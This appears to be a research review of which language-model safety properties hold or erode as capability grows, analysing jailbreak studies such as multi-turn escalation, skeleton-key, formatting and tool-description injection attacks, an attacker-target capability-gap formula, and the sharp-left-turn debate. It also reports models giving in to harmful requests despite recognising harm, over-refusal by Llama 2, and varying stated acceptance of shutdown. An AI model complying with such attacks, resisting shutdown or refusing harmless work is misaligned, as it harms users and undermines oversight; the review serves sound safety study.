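# Which safety properties of language models survive growth in capability, and which erode

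## What counts as a safety property, and what it means for capability to scale

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which sets its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. Further training, known as post-training, turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Newer models can write longer programs, solve harder mathematical problems and work for hours with little supervision.

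A safety property is a testable behaviour that people want for safety reasons. Such behaviours don't necessarily persist as models become more capable. In one small experiment, DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, gave way to gradual pressure far more often than the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

This report considers four safety properties. The first and simplest is refusing harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or a weapon. The second is maintaining that refusal throughout a conversation, which is harder because the user can rephrase the request and keep pushing. Single-turn tests use one message and one reply, while multi-turn tests run over several exchanges. The third is accuracy under pressure, which means keeping to a right answer when the user insists on a wrong one. Giving in to please the user is one form of sycophancy. The fourth is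 staying within the limits of a task, which matters when a model works as an agent, running commands or editing files for someone, and should leave alone anything the task doesn't cover. Success on one of these properties implies little about the others, so a model that never helps with a weapon may still agree with a user's bad arithmetic.

### The axes along which capability grows

"Scale" can mean at least six things:

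- Parameters: how many of those internal numbers the model has.
- Training compute: how much arithmetic went into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). It grows with the parameters and with the amount of text.
- Reasoning time: how much intermediate text the model writes before it answers. One model can run at several settings.
- Context length: how much text it can take in at once, including the conversation so far.
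- Length of task: how long a job an agent can carry through, often expressed as the time a skilled person would need.
- Successive releases: the step from one version of a product to the next.

Parameter count and training compute do not always rise together. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla only 70 billion, yet Chinchilla took slightly more compute to train, according to figures collected by Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. Which model is "bigger" therefore depends on whether size is measured in parameters or compute. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, consider compute the better guide to performance, but warn that comparing different model families by compute can mislead because each family has its own ratio of parameters to training text.

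The axes also work through different mechanisms. More parameters and more training text change what a model has learned, while extra reasoning time leaves the parameters unchanged and gives the model longer to use them. In one test from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied only the reasoning time and asked models whether they minded being switched off. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and hardly changed for DeepSeek-R1. This is weak evidence about danger, because the test was a multiple-choice question about stated preferences and the researchers singled it out from 15 safety-related tasks for its unusually clear trend. But it is enough to rule out a general law that longer reasoning makes models safer, or less safe.

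A model's behaviour can also vary with what is in its context. McKenzie and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence without correcting its mistakes. They found that adding worked examples to the prompt helped at first, but hurt performance at the two largest numbers of examples in three model families. Successive releases are the hardest case to interpret, because a new version may differ from the old one in size, data, reasoning and safety training all at once, and we cannot tell from a change in its behaviour which of them caused it.

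### Preserved, eroded, and what has to stay fixed

A property is preserved along an axis if, under comparable tests, its failure rate stays level or falls as capability grows. It is eroded if the rate rises. Both terms describe how the failure rate changes, regardless of how high it is. A model family whose failure rate falls from 60% to 50% has preserved the property, even though it still fails half the time. If the rate rises from 1% to 3%, the property has eroded, but the family may still be safer than most.

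For refusal, the usual failure rate is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a judge finds that the model gave the harmful content sought. The judge may be a person or a program, often a language model. An "attempt" may not be a single try, though. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates generally count goals, and a goal may count as met if any one of many tries worked.

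That makes exposure, the number of chances to fail, the easiest thing to get wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues took apart a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The older attack had a single reply per request in which to succeed. The new one had 392, and needed only the most promising of them to work. If each try has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

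$$1-(1-p)^K$$

and with $p$ at 1% and $K$ at 392 that comes to 98%. Almost any model looks broken under such a count.

The same arithmetic applies to long conversations and long tasks. Suppose an agent oversteps its limits once in every 1,000 steps, whatever the job. It will overstep at least once in about 1% of ten-step jobs and 39% of 500-step jobs. Safety has eroded a great deal when measured per job, even though the rate per step hasn't changed. Both measures are useful, but a comparison between two models has to use the same one for both.

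The judge must make the same mistakes on both models, which is a stricter condition than using the same judge. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of safe replies that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both fail exactly half the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. One system nevertheless scores 46% and the other 60%. (Catching 76% of successes and wrongly flagging 16% of safe replies gives the lower score; 90% and 30% give the higher.) The worry is not only theoretical. They cite an earlier study in which two different judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance, an error that was rare with other models. A new generation with a new style of answering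 could look safer or less safe for no better reason.

A comparison between models also has to keep the attacker fixed, or at least account for its strength. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) found that the success rate of an automated attack rises smoothly with the computation it uses, whether or not the model has special defences. Testing last year's model with a weak attacker and this year's with a strong one therefore mostly measures the difference between the attackers.

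Post-training also complicates comparisons of safety across model sizes. Howe and colleagues ran automated attacks on models of many sizes that had learned simple classification tasks but had received no safety training. On film reviews, size seemed to help a lot. The attack almost always succeeded against a model with 7.6 million parameters, but succeeded less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. The trend was consistent in the Qwen2.5 models sold as assistants, where each larger model maintained its refusals better than the next smaller one. The researchers attributed this to safety training, from which larger models learn more per example. This is a reasonable inference, though little is public about how Qwen2.5 was trained. If it is right, a curve of safety against size partly reflects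 what developers did in post-training.

*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an early account of the same project, reported that random details of training could matter more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. Even a large difference between one small model and one large one is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

### Refusal, incapacity and over-refusal

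A model can fail to produce harmful content because it declines or because it doesn't know how. Take two models, with invented numbers, that each receive the same 100 harmful requests:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 40 | 90 |
| Tries to help | 60 | 10 |
| Tries to help and gives usable harmful content | 3 | 9 |

If the judge looks for usable content, the attack success rate triples from 3% to 9%, and safety has eroded. If the judge looks for willingness, failures drop from 60% to 10%, and safety has improved. The first measure is the right one for estimating how much harm the model could do today, while the second is better evidence of whether the safety training worked. The small model's 3% rate is low almost entirely because the model knows too little chemistry, not because it refuses, so the rate would rise if the same model learned more.

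Howe and colleagues handle part of this problem by counting only the cases that a model got right before the attack, which for harmful questions means the ones it refused. Without this filter, a model that would have failed anyway looks like one that the attack defeated. The filter makes a real difference for small models, since the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested refused only about 56% of the harmful questions before the attack, while the largest refused 98%. It does not help when a model stops refusing under attack but then writes nonsense, because whether the attack succeeded then depends on what the judge counts as an answer.

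The opposite error is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so a low rate means little without an over-refusal rate. Test sets can hide over-refusal by including harmless requests among the harmful ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a well-known set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activity, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. A model scores better on such a test by over-refusing, and a newer model that has learned to tell harmless questions from harmful ones may appear to have become less safe.

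### Inverse scaling, and trends that turned round

The idea that a behaviour might get worse as models grow, now called inverse scaling, predates today's assistants. An early and influential case came from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave a true but uninformative answer, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

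The researchers proposed that models learn to imitate human text, including its misconceptions, and that larger models imitate it better. Two checks support this. Larger models did better when the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, so the form of the questions was not the obstacle. Larger models were also less truthful in a separate family, GPT-Neo/J, which had played no part in selecting the questions. This matters because the researchers had removed many questions that the largest GPT-3 reliably got right, which biased the test against that model. Still, some of the small models' truthfulness again came from incapacity. The test counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always gave that answer would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore scored informativeness separately, and larger models did better on that measure.

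The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, then invited more examples and drew 99 submissions. McKenzie and colleagues, who report the results, awarded eleven third prizes and nothing higher, in large part because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world. They suggest four reasons why larger models can do worse. Larger models can repeat memorised text instead of following instructions, such as finishing a proverb in the usual way when told to end it differently. They can copy human mistakes, as in TruthfulQA. They can do an easier task that resembles the real one, such as answering a question as if the word "not" were missing. Or they can follow a misleading pattern in the examples supplied with the question.

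The entry closest to security concerned prompt injection, in which text that a model is supposed to process contains a command that it should ignore. The smallest models could not do the underlying task at all. Performance improved up to about $10^{21}$ FLOPs of training and then declined, because the models had become good enough at following instructions to follow the injected ones. A study that stopped at the middle of that range would have reported that size was solving the problem. (The measure reflected the models' confidence as well as their choices, so part of the decline may come from larger models being more sure of the same wrong answer.)

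Worsening trends could also reverse with scale. Wei and colleagues ran the eleven winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest results. Only four tasks still got steadily worse with size. Six had become U-shaped, with performance falling and then recovering, and one improved throughout. They tentatively suggest that mid-sized models are just capable enough to do an easier, wrong task, while large models can ignore it and do the right one. On several of the U-shaped tasks, though, the largest model did no better than the smallest. For the four tasks that still got worse, adding a single worked example to the prompt made the trend flat or U-shaped.

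In 2025, Gema and colleagues gave nine of the prize tasks to three newer reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and found that longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. They also found failures that those tasks had not revealed. On a trivial counting question padded with irrelevant numbers, Claude Opus 4 was right almost always without extended reasoning but only 85–90% of the time with a lot of it. In the worst case, with five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest.

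## The experiment that raised the question, and the explanations offered

The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 3B comes from Failure-First, a small project that tests how language models fail under attack, especially models that control robots. Adrian Wedd is the only author named on its papers. Failure-First's *State of Embodied AI Safety March 2026* (2026) describes the project as independent and self-funded, though the project also sells safety testing.

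Failure-First tested two kinds of multi-turn attack. Multi-turn escalation starts with harmless questions and moves towards a harmful one in small steps. A "skeleton key" attack tries to persuade the model that its usual rules don't apply before making the harmful request. Escalation succeeded in roughly 80–90% of attempts against DeepSeek-R1 and roughly 10% against Llama 3.2 3B. The skeleton key also worked on reasoning models, but small models without reasoning refused it in all 21 recorded conversations.

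The authors planned to test eight combinations of models but stopped at four, with 100 conversations in total, because the service they used to access the models limited their usage. They call the findings "hypothesis-generating rather than conclusive" and end by asking which safety properties survive growth in capability and which erode.

### The coupling hypothesis

Failure-First's explanation is "capability-vulnerability coupling": the abilities that make a model good at complex tasks also expose it to certain attacks. For escalation, the ability in question is coherence over many turns. The argument goes like this:

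1. A useful assistant has to carry a conversation forward. If someone has spent nine messages refining an essay, the tenth reply must fit the essay as it now stands.
2. An escalating attacker uses those messages to change what the conversation seems to be about. No single message is alarming, because each asks for only slightly more than the one before.
3. A coherent model reads every new request in the light of what came earlier. By the end, the harmful request looks like a small extension of the previous reply.
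4. A model that loses the thread, or judges every message afresh, meets the harmful request without that preparation and refuses it.

If this is right, Llama resists only because its ability is limited, and a better model would not resist. Reasoning could make a model more vulnerable, since it writes out steps towards the harmful answer and each step looks justified given the last. Failure-First explains the skeleton-key result in the same way. Small models can't follow the pretext well enough to change their behaviour, so they fall back on their safety training.

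This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that Llama 3.2 3B is worse than DeepSeek-R1 at following a conversation, which Failure-First didn't measure. It also didn't run an ablation, a test that removes one ingredient (here the conversation history or the reasoning) to see whether the effect disappears. The project acknowledges this and lists differences in training data, post-training and system prompts as other possible causes.

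### What two unrelated models can show

The DeepSeek-R1 model in the experiment was probably one of the small versions that share the name, not the original with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek made the small versions by training other companies' models on R1's output. *Failure-First Evaluation of Embodied AI Safety* (Wedd, 2026), a draft paper, reports that multi-turn escalation succeeded 85% of the time against the version with 1.5 billion parameters, which is in the middle of the headline range of 80–90%. If the headline range describes that version, the more vulnerable model was half the size of Llama 3.2 3B.

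It also becomes harder to believe that Llama refused because it was too limited to do anything else. In Failure-First's *Capability Does Not Imply Safety*, the skeleton key succeeded about 57% of the time against the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. If a model half Llama's size can follow the pretext, size alone didn't stop Llama from following it. In another experiment, Wedd planted harmful instructions in material such as the descriptions of a model's tools, and Llama 3.2 3B followed them in at least 90% of 50 scenarios. So it can act on bad instructions found in its context. (That experiment didn't involve long conversations, so Llama may still be poor at keeping track of ten exchanges.)

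Post-training could account for the whole gap. *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (Wedd, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded every time against two small models trained on R1's output, including one with 1.5 billion parameters, and concludes that R1's refusals don't carry over to such models. An earlier pilot put the rate for the 1.5-billion-parameter model at about 40%, so the figure depends heavily on the attacks and the grading. A model with weak refusals will comply under escalation whether or not it is coherent. To rule this out, we'd want to know how often each model complied when asked directly for the same harmful content, but the original post doesn't report this.

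Small numbers are less of a problem for the main comparison than one might expect. Wedd had 20 conversations for the DeepSeek model, which puts a 95% interval of about 64% to 95% around the 85%. The post gives no count for Llama's 10%, but with a similar number of attempts chance could hardly produce a gap that wide. The zero is weaker evidence. If a skeleton key has a chance $p$ of success each time, the chance of 21 refusals in a row is

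$$(1-p)^{21}$$

which is still about 2.5% when $p$ is 16%. The 95% interval for 0 out of 21 therefore reaches about 16%, a rate nobody would call immunity.

The grading is also odd, because Failure-First used DeepSeek-R1 1.5B as the judge, apparently the same model on which escalation had succeeded. According to Wedd's annual report, this judge wrongly flagged 31% of replies in a harmless control set. If it made that mistake as often here and caught every real success, a measured rate of 85% would correspond to a true rate of about 78%, and the gap would remain. Excluding partial answers makes a larger difference, lowering the DeepSeek rate from 85% to 65%.

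Failure-First has withdrawn a similar claim before. *Capability Does Not Imply Safety* originally reported that attacks on the reasoning process succeeded 86% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B, more often than against smaller models. That figure was based on only seven usable replies, and a keyword-matching program had misclassified their helpful, step-by-step style as compliance. With better grading and 20–25 attempts per model, success rates across eight models were between 4% and 17%, with no significant trend by size. The project deserves credit for publishing the correction itself, but the error is a reason not to rely on its next similar result.

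Fixed scripts may also have made Llama look better than it is. Failure-First sent the same sequence of messages whatever the model replied, so a misunderstanding early on could spoil the rest of the attack. *AVISE* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI systems, compares scripted multi-turn attacks with versions that a second language model had reworked. The reworked attacks revealed the targets' weakness, and several models of different sizes failed against them at least 40% of the time.

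Later data suggest that the 80–90% figure isn't typical of models in general. In the draft paper, escalation succeeded against Qwen3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, in 43% of 14 usable conversations. Wedd's annual report includes 163 graded escalation results across the project's models, which complied fully in 24% of cases and at least partially in 39%. This larger sample is also an imperfect measure of escalation, because Failure-First ran some of the scenarios as single messages.

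The experiment gives decent evidence that one small model is much easier to wear down than another, but very little evidence about why.

### What a proper control would look like

Failure-First's *The Capability-Safety Transition Zone* proposes a better design, in which Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters would all receive the same safety training before being tested. This would remove the difference between developers, but it wouldn't isolate coherence, because a larger model differs from a smaller one in much more than its ability to follow a conversation.

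To test the role of coherence, an experimenter has to keep the model fixed and change the conversation. Each model would receive the harmful request alone, at the end of an escalation, and after a harmless conversation of the same length. If the coupling hypothesis is right, escalation should do much more damage than either of the other settings, and the extra damage should grow with coherence. The experimenter would measure coherence separately, for instance by checking how well each model uses details from earlier in a harmless exchange. Running the same conversations with reasoning on and off would show what reasoning adds.

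An attacker that adapts to the replies should run alongside the fixed script, and people should check a sample of the judge's decisions. About 100 independent conversations per condition are enough for a good chance of telling a 10% failure rate from a 25% one.

### Safety training that covers less ground than capability

An older explanation is that safety training does not extend far enough. *Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei and colleagues (not the Wei behind the U-shaped trends), proposes two ways safety training fails.

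The first explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and penalise it for refusing harmless ones, but they also train it to refuse harmful ones. An attacker can write a request that makes following instructions conflict with refusing. The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model's general abilities come from a very wide range of text, whereas its safety training covers much less, so in some situations the model is competent but its safety training doesn't make it refuse.

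*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) applies both ideas to conversations. A model learns to follow a user's instructions from one turn to the next, which can conflict with refusing. Safety training also contains few multi-turn conversations, so long dialogues are unfamiliar to the model. This account fits Failure-First's result as well as coupling does, but the remedy is different. If the problem is missing data, developers can fix it by adding multi-turn conversations to safety training, without making the model less coherent. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same diagnosis and tests whether attacks that a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

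Some of Wedd's later results also suggest that refusals can cover only a narrow range of requests. Qwen3 8B complied with only 15% of 59 prompts from AdvBench, a well-known public set of harmful requests, but with 98% of 60 attacks of kinds not found in any public dataset. Wedd suspects that the AdvBench prompts, or something derived from them, were in the model's training data. That would be an extreme case of mismatched generalisation, in which the model has learned to refuse particular wordings. However, part of the 83-percentage-point gap may reflect harder attacks. The same comparison on one of Nvidia's models gave a gap of 33 points.

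Competing objectives are easier to see when an attacker asks for harmful content in a strict output format. Against ordinary attacks, Failure-First measured success rates of 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 9% for GPT-5.2 and 2% for Gemini 3 Flash. With the formatting demand, these rose to 30%, 42% and 24%, on about 20 attempts each. The project takes this to mean that better models are more vulnerable, because they are better at following formats.

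The project's other figures don't support that conclusion. Formatting attacks succeeded 88% of the time against a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 91% of the time against models with 4 to 14 billion. Unless differences in grading explain their lower failure rate, the strongest models fail least often against these attacks too, though their advantage is much smaller than against ordinary attacks. By the definition used here, the property is preserved, even though the formatting demand cancels much of the effect of safety training.

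Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a much broader claim. In his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which AI systems start to work really well in domains far outside their training, specifically domains that let them reshape the world as humans, unlike chimpanzees, have done. He expects that alignment, roughly a system's tendency to pursue what its makers intended, won't generalise along with these capabilities. In a follow-up, he adds that the turn would probably break many of the alignment properties that had held until then.

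*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that capability generalises better than alignment because neural network training favours simple solutions. This preference makes a system that acts smart in training likely to act smart elsewhere, but it does much less to make a system that acts aligned in training act aligned elsewhere. The essay also argues that the main obstacle is not overfitting that leaves a model confused about what its supervisors want. This explanation differs from mismatched generalisation. More varied safety data should help a model that has learned its rules too narrowly, but might do little for one that knows the rules and has no lasting motive to follow them.

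Soares's prediction is difficult to test with refusals in a chat window, because it concerns a future transition and refusals could improve steadily until then. A 1.5-billion-parameter model giving in to a scripted conversation doesn't support the prediction either, since nobody thinks such a model has gone through that transition.

### The case that alignment generalises at least as far

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in a 2024 post, that alignment likely generalises further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, summarises the optimistic argument as the claim that if a system is robustly motivated to be obedient, helpful or harmless, that motivation can guide it in a wide variety of situations. The idea has some intuitive appeal, since someone who wants to avoid hurting people already has that wish on the first day of a new job, before they have learned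 the skills.

The pessimists reply that this assumes training has produced a robust motivation, which is the point in dispute. A model might instead have learned something that matches harmlessness in training but differs from it elsewhere. The optimists also reject one of the analogies behind the sharp left turn. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that human evolution provides no evidence for such a turn.

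*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review that ends up mostly pessimistic, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision AI systems will have. This seems right, and it affects what one should measure. A model that answers one question at a time, with people reviewing the results and retraining it, may stay within the conditions where it behaves safely. A system that works alone for days has many more chances to behave unsafely before anyone corrects it.

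Applied to today's models, the optimistic view implies that refusals should carry over to new settings at least as well as competence does. The formatting results count against this, because the leading models could produce the requested format well, yet their refusals weakened considerably in it. A defender of Millidge could answer that refusal training instils a habit rather than a motivation, so its failures tell us little about how a real motivation would generalise. That answer is fair, but it makes the view harder to test on existing models.

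### Capability as a help in applying rules

Another, simpler reason for optimism is that refusing well takes skill. A model has to recognise harmful requests when they are disguised and tell when an exception to a rule applies. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) describes conflicting expectations for reasoning models. Explicit reasoning may help a model recognise malicious intent, but showing that reasoning to users may also reveal weaknesses for an attacker to exploit.

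Failure-First's tests with encoded requests show both incapacity and refusal. Llama 3.2 3B couldn't decode the requests and produced nonsense. GPT-5.2 decoded them, recognised what they asked for and refused.

Recognising harm isn't enough to make a model refuse, however. Failure-First tested a series of Qwen3.5 models whose safety training had been deliberately removed. Counting both full and partial compliance, the rate was at or near 100% at every size. Full compliance alone fell with size, from 100% at 0.8 and 2 billion parameters to 79% at 4 billion and 47% at 9 billion. The larger models had learned cautious language from their general training and added warnings to harmful answers they still gave, so the fall in full compliance doesn't mean they had recovered some safety of their own.

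Wedd found something similar in models that still had their safety training. Of 2,554 replies with visible reasoning, 624 contained a sign that the model had recognised a safety problem, and in 274 of those (44%) it complied anyway. Larger models recognised harm more often, but were about as likely as smaller ones to comply despite recognising it. Wedd's range of roughly 27–35% across model sizes is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 44%, so the breakdown needs some caution. Still, the finding distinguishes recognising harm from acting on that recognition, which "understanding the rules" tends to conflate. Greater capability may improve recognition a great deal but do much less to make models act on it.

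*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reported that turning on extended reasoning in the same underlying model cut the success rate of a multi-turn attack from 97% to 42%. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Failure-First's account of reasoning.

### Training effort rather than scale

As the Failure-First project collected more results, it gave more weight to a different explanation. *Failure-First* (Wedd, 2026), a draft paper covering 190 models, concludes that safety follows investment in training rather than scale. Outsiders can't easily check this because the project shares the graded transcripts only with selected researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

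*The Capability-Safety Transition Zone* gives the fullest breakdown of attack success by model size, using 3,419 results from 44 models. The success rate rises and falls repeatedly as size increases. For example, it is 36% for models below 2 billion parameters, 18% between 2 and 3 billion, 35% between 7 and 12 billion, and 42% above 200 billion. Much of this pattern reflects which models were in each group. Llama 3.2 produced 241 of the 250 results in the 2–3 billion group, and DeepSeek-R1 produced 148 of the 156 in the group above 200 billion.

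The analysis attributes Llama 3.2's low rate to effective safety training. This undercuts Failure-First's explanation in the original post, which was that the model resisted because it lacked ability. Elsewhere the project claims that safety training has no apparent effect below about 3 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with either explanation.

Failure-First's *Safety Training Return on Investment* reports that, across 21 models from 12 companies, the identity of the company explains 65.3% of the variation in attack success, while the number of parameters explains only 1.1%. The project describes the company as 57.5 times more predictive than the parameter count.

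That ratio is badly misleading. With 12 companies and only 21 models, many companies have just one or two models, and a label that applies to a single model will "explain" that model's score perfectly. If someone shuffled the company names at random, the share they explained would still average

$$\frac{12-1}{21-1}=55\%$$

so the observed 65% is only a little better than chance. A standard F-test on these figures gives a value of about 1.5, where statistical significance requires about 3.1.

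The small effect of size is also uncertain. Failure-First estimates that it would need more than 60 models to detect a change of two or three percentage points per doubling in size. Its models range from 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, about nine doublings, so a change that small could add up to 18 to 27 points across the range without being reliably detected.

Comparisons within one company are more informative. Attack success rates fell with size across three OpenAI models, from 52% to 41% to 15%. They stayed roughly flat across three Nvidia models, at 40%, 36% and 41%. For Mistral they rose from 0% at 7 billion parameters to 30% at 123 billion, although Failure-First suspects that the smaller model couldn't parse the attacks. Attacks succeeded 52% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini but never against its GPT-4.1 mini, which the project estimates to be about the same size, so neither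 size nor company explains that difference.

Together, these results make it unlikely that parameter count determines how well a model refuses, but they don't show that safety training does. Failure-First's *Safety Training ROI* acknowledges that a company's name is a proxy for everything the company does besides adding parameters, and none of the studies measured how much safety training each model received. The prompts also differed somewhat between companies.

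Effort and scale may not be separate causes. Larger models learn more from each safety example, but Howe and colleagues found that they also need more computation to learn to resist attacks. A company that trains a larger model on the same safety data could therefore still end up with a less safe model if it doesn't increase its computing budget for safety enough.

### What each explanation predicts

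The explanations lead to different predictions as capability grows. The middle column assumes that safety training stays the same, except for the training-effort account.

| Explanation | Expected trend | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-vulnerability coupling | Failures under multi-turn escalation rise with coherence; single-turn failures need not | Within one model family, coherence improves and failures under escalation don't rise |
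| Narrow safety training | Failures rise wherever new abilities go beyond the situations covered in safety training | Safety training on the missing situations makes no difference |
| Sharp left turn | Safety may look stable for a long time, then many properties break as systems start to work well far outside their training | Systems make that transition with their safety properties intact |
| Alignment generalises at least as far | Safe behaviour carries over to new settings at least as well as skill does | Skill carries over to a new setting and safe behaviour doesn't |
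| Capability helps in applying rules | Failures fall, especially on disguised or complicated requests | More capable models recognise harm more often but comply just as often |
| Training effort | Failures follow the amount and quality of safety training, with little trend by size | Failures change steadily with size when safety training is the same |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, for different properties or at different levels of capability. Coupling and narrow safety training are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict that a coherent model with little multi-turn safety training will give way to escalation. Adding that training and measuring coherence again would help distinguish them. If the model now resists escalation and follows harmless conversations as well as before, the original weakness came from a gap in the training data. If it resists only by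 becoming worse at long conversations, Failure-First was right that coherence and vulnerability to escalation are coupled.

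## Refusal when attacker and target both grow more capable

The Failure-First experiment varied the target and kept the attack the same, but in practice attackers improve too. Someone who wants harmful content from a chatbot can use a second language model to write the requests, and that model gets better from year to year just as the chatbot does. To find out how refusal changes when both improve, researchers need to test attackers and targets of many strengths.

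Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The 29 targets were 22 downloadable models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families and seven commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers also used the 22 downloadable models as the attackers, after removing their safety training so that they wouldn't refuse to attack.

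The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to physics. Scores run from 0 to 1, and random guessing scores about 0.11. The attackers scored between 0.15 and 0.62.

Each attacker tried to get the target to produce 50 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public test set, using up to four kinds of automated attack, three single-turn and one that escalates over several turns. The attacker had up to 25 attempts at each behaviour and succeeded if a separate judge model classified any attempt as successful. For each attacker-target pair, the researchers kept only the result of the most successful attack. These rules favour the attacker, so the success rates are a poor guide to everyday risk, but they allow reasonable comparisons between pairs.

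The researchers also gave every target the same cautious standing instructions, under which the targets seldom complied with a plain harmful request.

### Stronger attackers, stronger targets

An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84. This is good evidence that capability helps attackers, because they all faced largely the same targets, so differences in the targets' safety training can't explain the rise.

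The correlation was strongest for the exam's social-science subjects, such as psychology, and weaker for science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on persuasion and an understanding of people. That may be true, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion, and models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others.

Stronger attackers seem to succeed more often because they write better attempts, not just because they choose better among them. During an attack, a judge model scores each reply and passes the score back to the attacker. In another check, the researchers kept the attacker the same and substituted better judges, and success over 25 attempts hardly changed. Better judges helped only when the attacker had to pick a single best attempt.

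The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell gently as the target's score approached 0.62, the score of the strongest attacker, and steeply beyond that. With four models excluded, an S-shaped curve accounts for 83% of the variation between targets ($R^2=0.83$). On this evidence, refusal survives as targets grow more capable, provided the attackers stay the same.

The four models left out, Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 8B, resisted attack far better than expected from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues point out that Llama 2 is known for over-refusal, and that Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training, in which a model is trained to respond correctly to attacks. Later Llama models followed the same trend as other developers' models.

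Leaving these models out makes capability look more decisive than it is, since they are the clearest cases in which the strength of a model's safety training doesn't match its capability. The omission is defensible if the aim is to describe what most developers now release. But a weak model can resist a much stronger attacker, and a developer can lose this resistance from one release to the next while capability goes up. Part of Llama 2's resistance also made it less useful, an effect the study didn't measure.

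### The capability-gap formula

Panfilov and colleagues turn these results into a formula. Percentages are awkward to model because they stop at 0 and 100, so the formula uses the logit, which stretches out both ends of the scale:

$$\text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The capability gap between an attacker with exam score $a$ and a target with exam score $t$ is

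$$\delta=\text{logit}(a)-\text{logit}(t)$$

and the success rate follows from

$$\text{logit}(\text{success})=k\,\delta+b$$

Here $k$ is how strongly success depends on the gap, and $b$ sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The researchers' forecasts use $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$, the median values when the four exceptional models are excluded.

An attacker with a score of 0.898, which the researchers assume for a human, succeeds about 31% of the time against a target with the same score, because the gap is zero and the logit of success is −0.79. Against a target at 0.95, the gap is 2.18 − 2.94, or about −0.77, so the logit of success is 1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79 = −2.12 and the success rate falls to about 11%.

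According to the formula, a system can also become less safe after its release without changing, because attackers become more capable. If a chatbot has a score of 0.62, an attacker scoring 0.40 would succeed about 9% of the time, one scoring 0.62 about 31%, and one scoring 0.80 about 68%. The researchers therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

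If attacker and target improve together and the gap stays at zero, $k$ drops out of the formula and only $b$ matters. Refusal is then preserved only if $b$ doesn't rise as models become more capable.

### When the attacker keeps pace with the target

The researchers fitted $k$ and $b$ separately for individual targets. The value of $b$ is −4.15 for Llama 2 7B and 2.98 for Qwen2.5 32B, so an equally capable attacker would succeed less than 2% of the time against the Llama model and about 95% of the time against the Qwen model.

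The table compares the smallest and largest models within one release, using these fits. The middle column gives the predicted success rate of an attacker exactly as capable as the target. The last column gives the prediction for the strongest attacker in the study, which has a score of 0.62.

| Release and sizes (billions of parameters) | Equally capable attacker | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
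| Llama 2, 7 → 70 | 2% → 5% | 12% → 14% |
| Llama 3, 8 → 70 | 14% → 52% | 34% → 58% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 → 70 | 39% → 82% | 69% → 85% |
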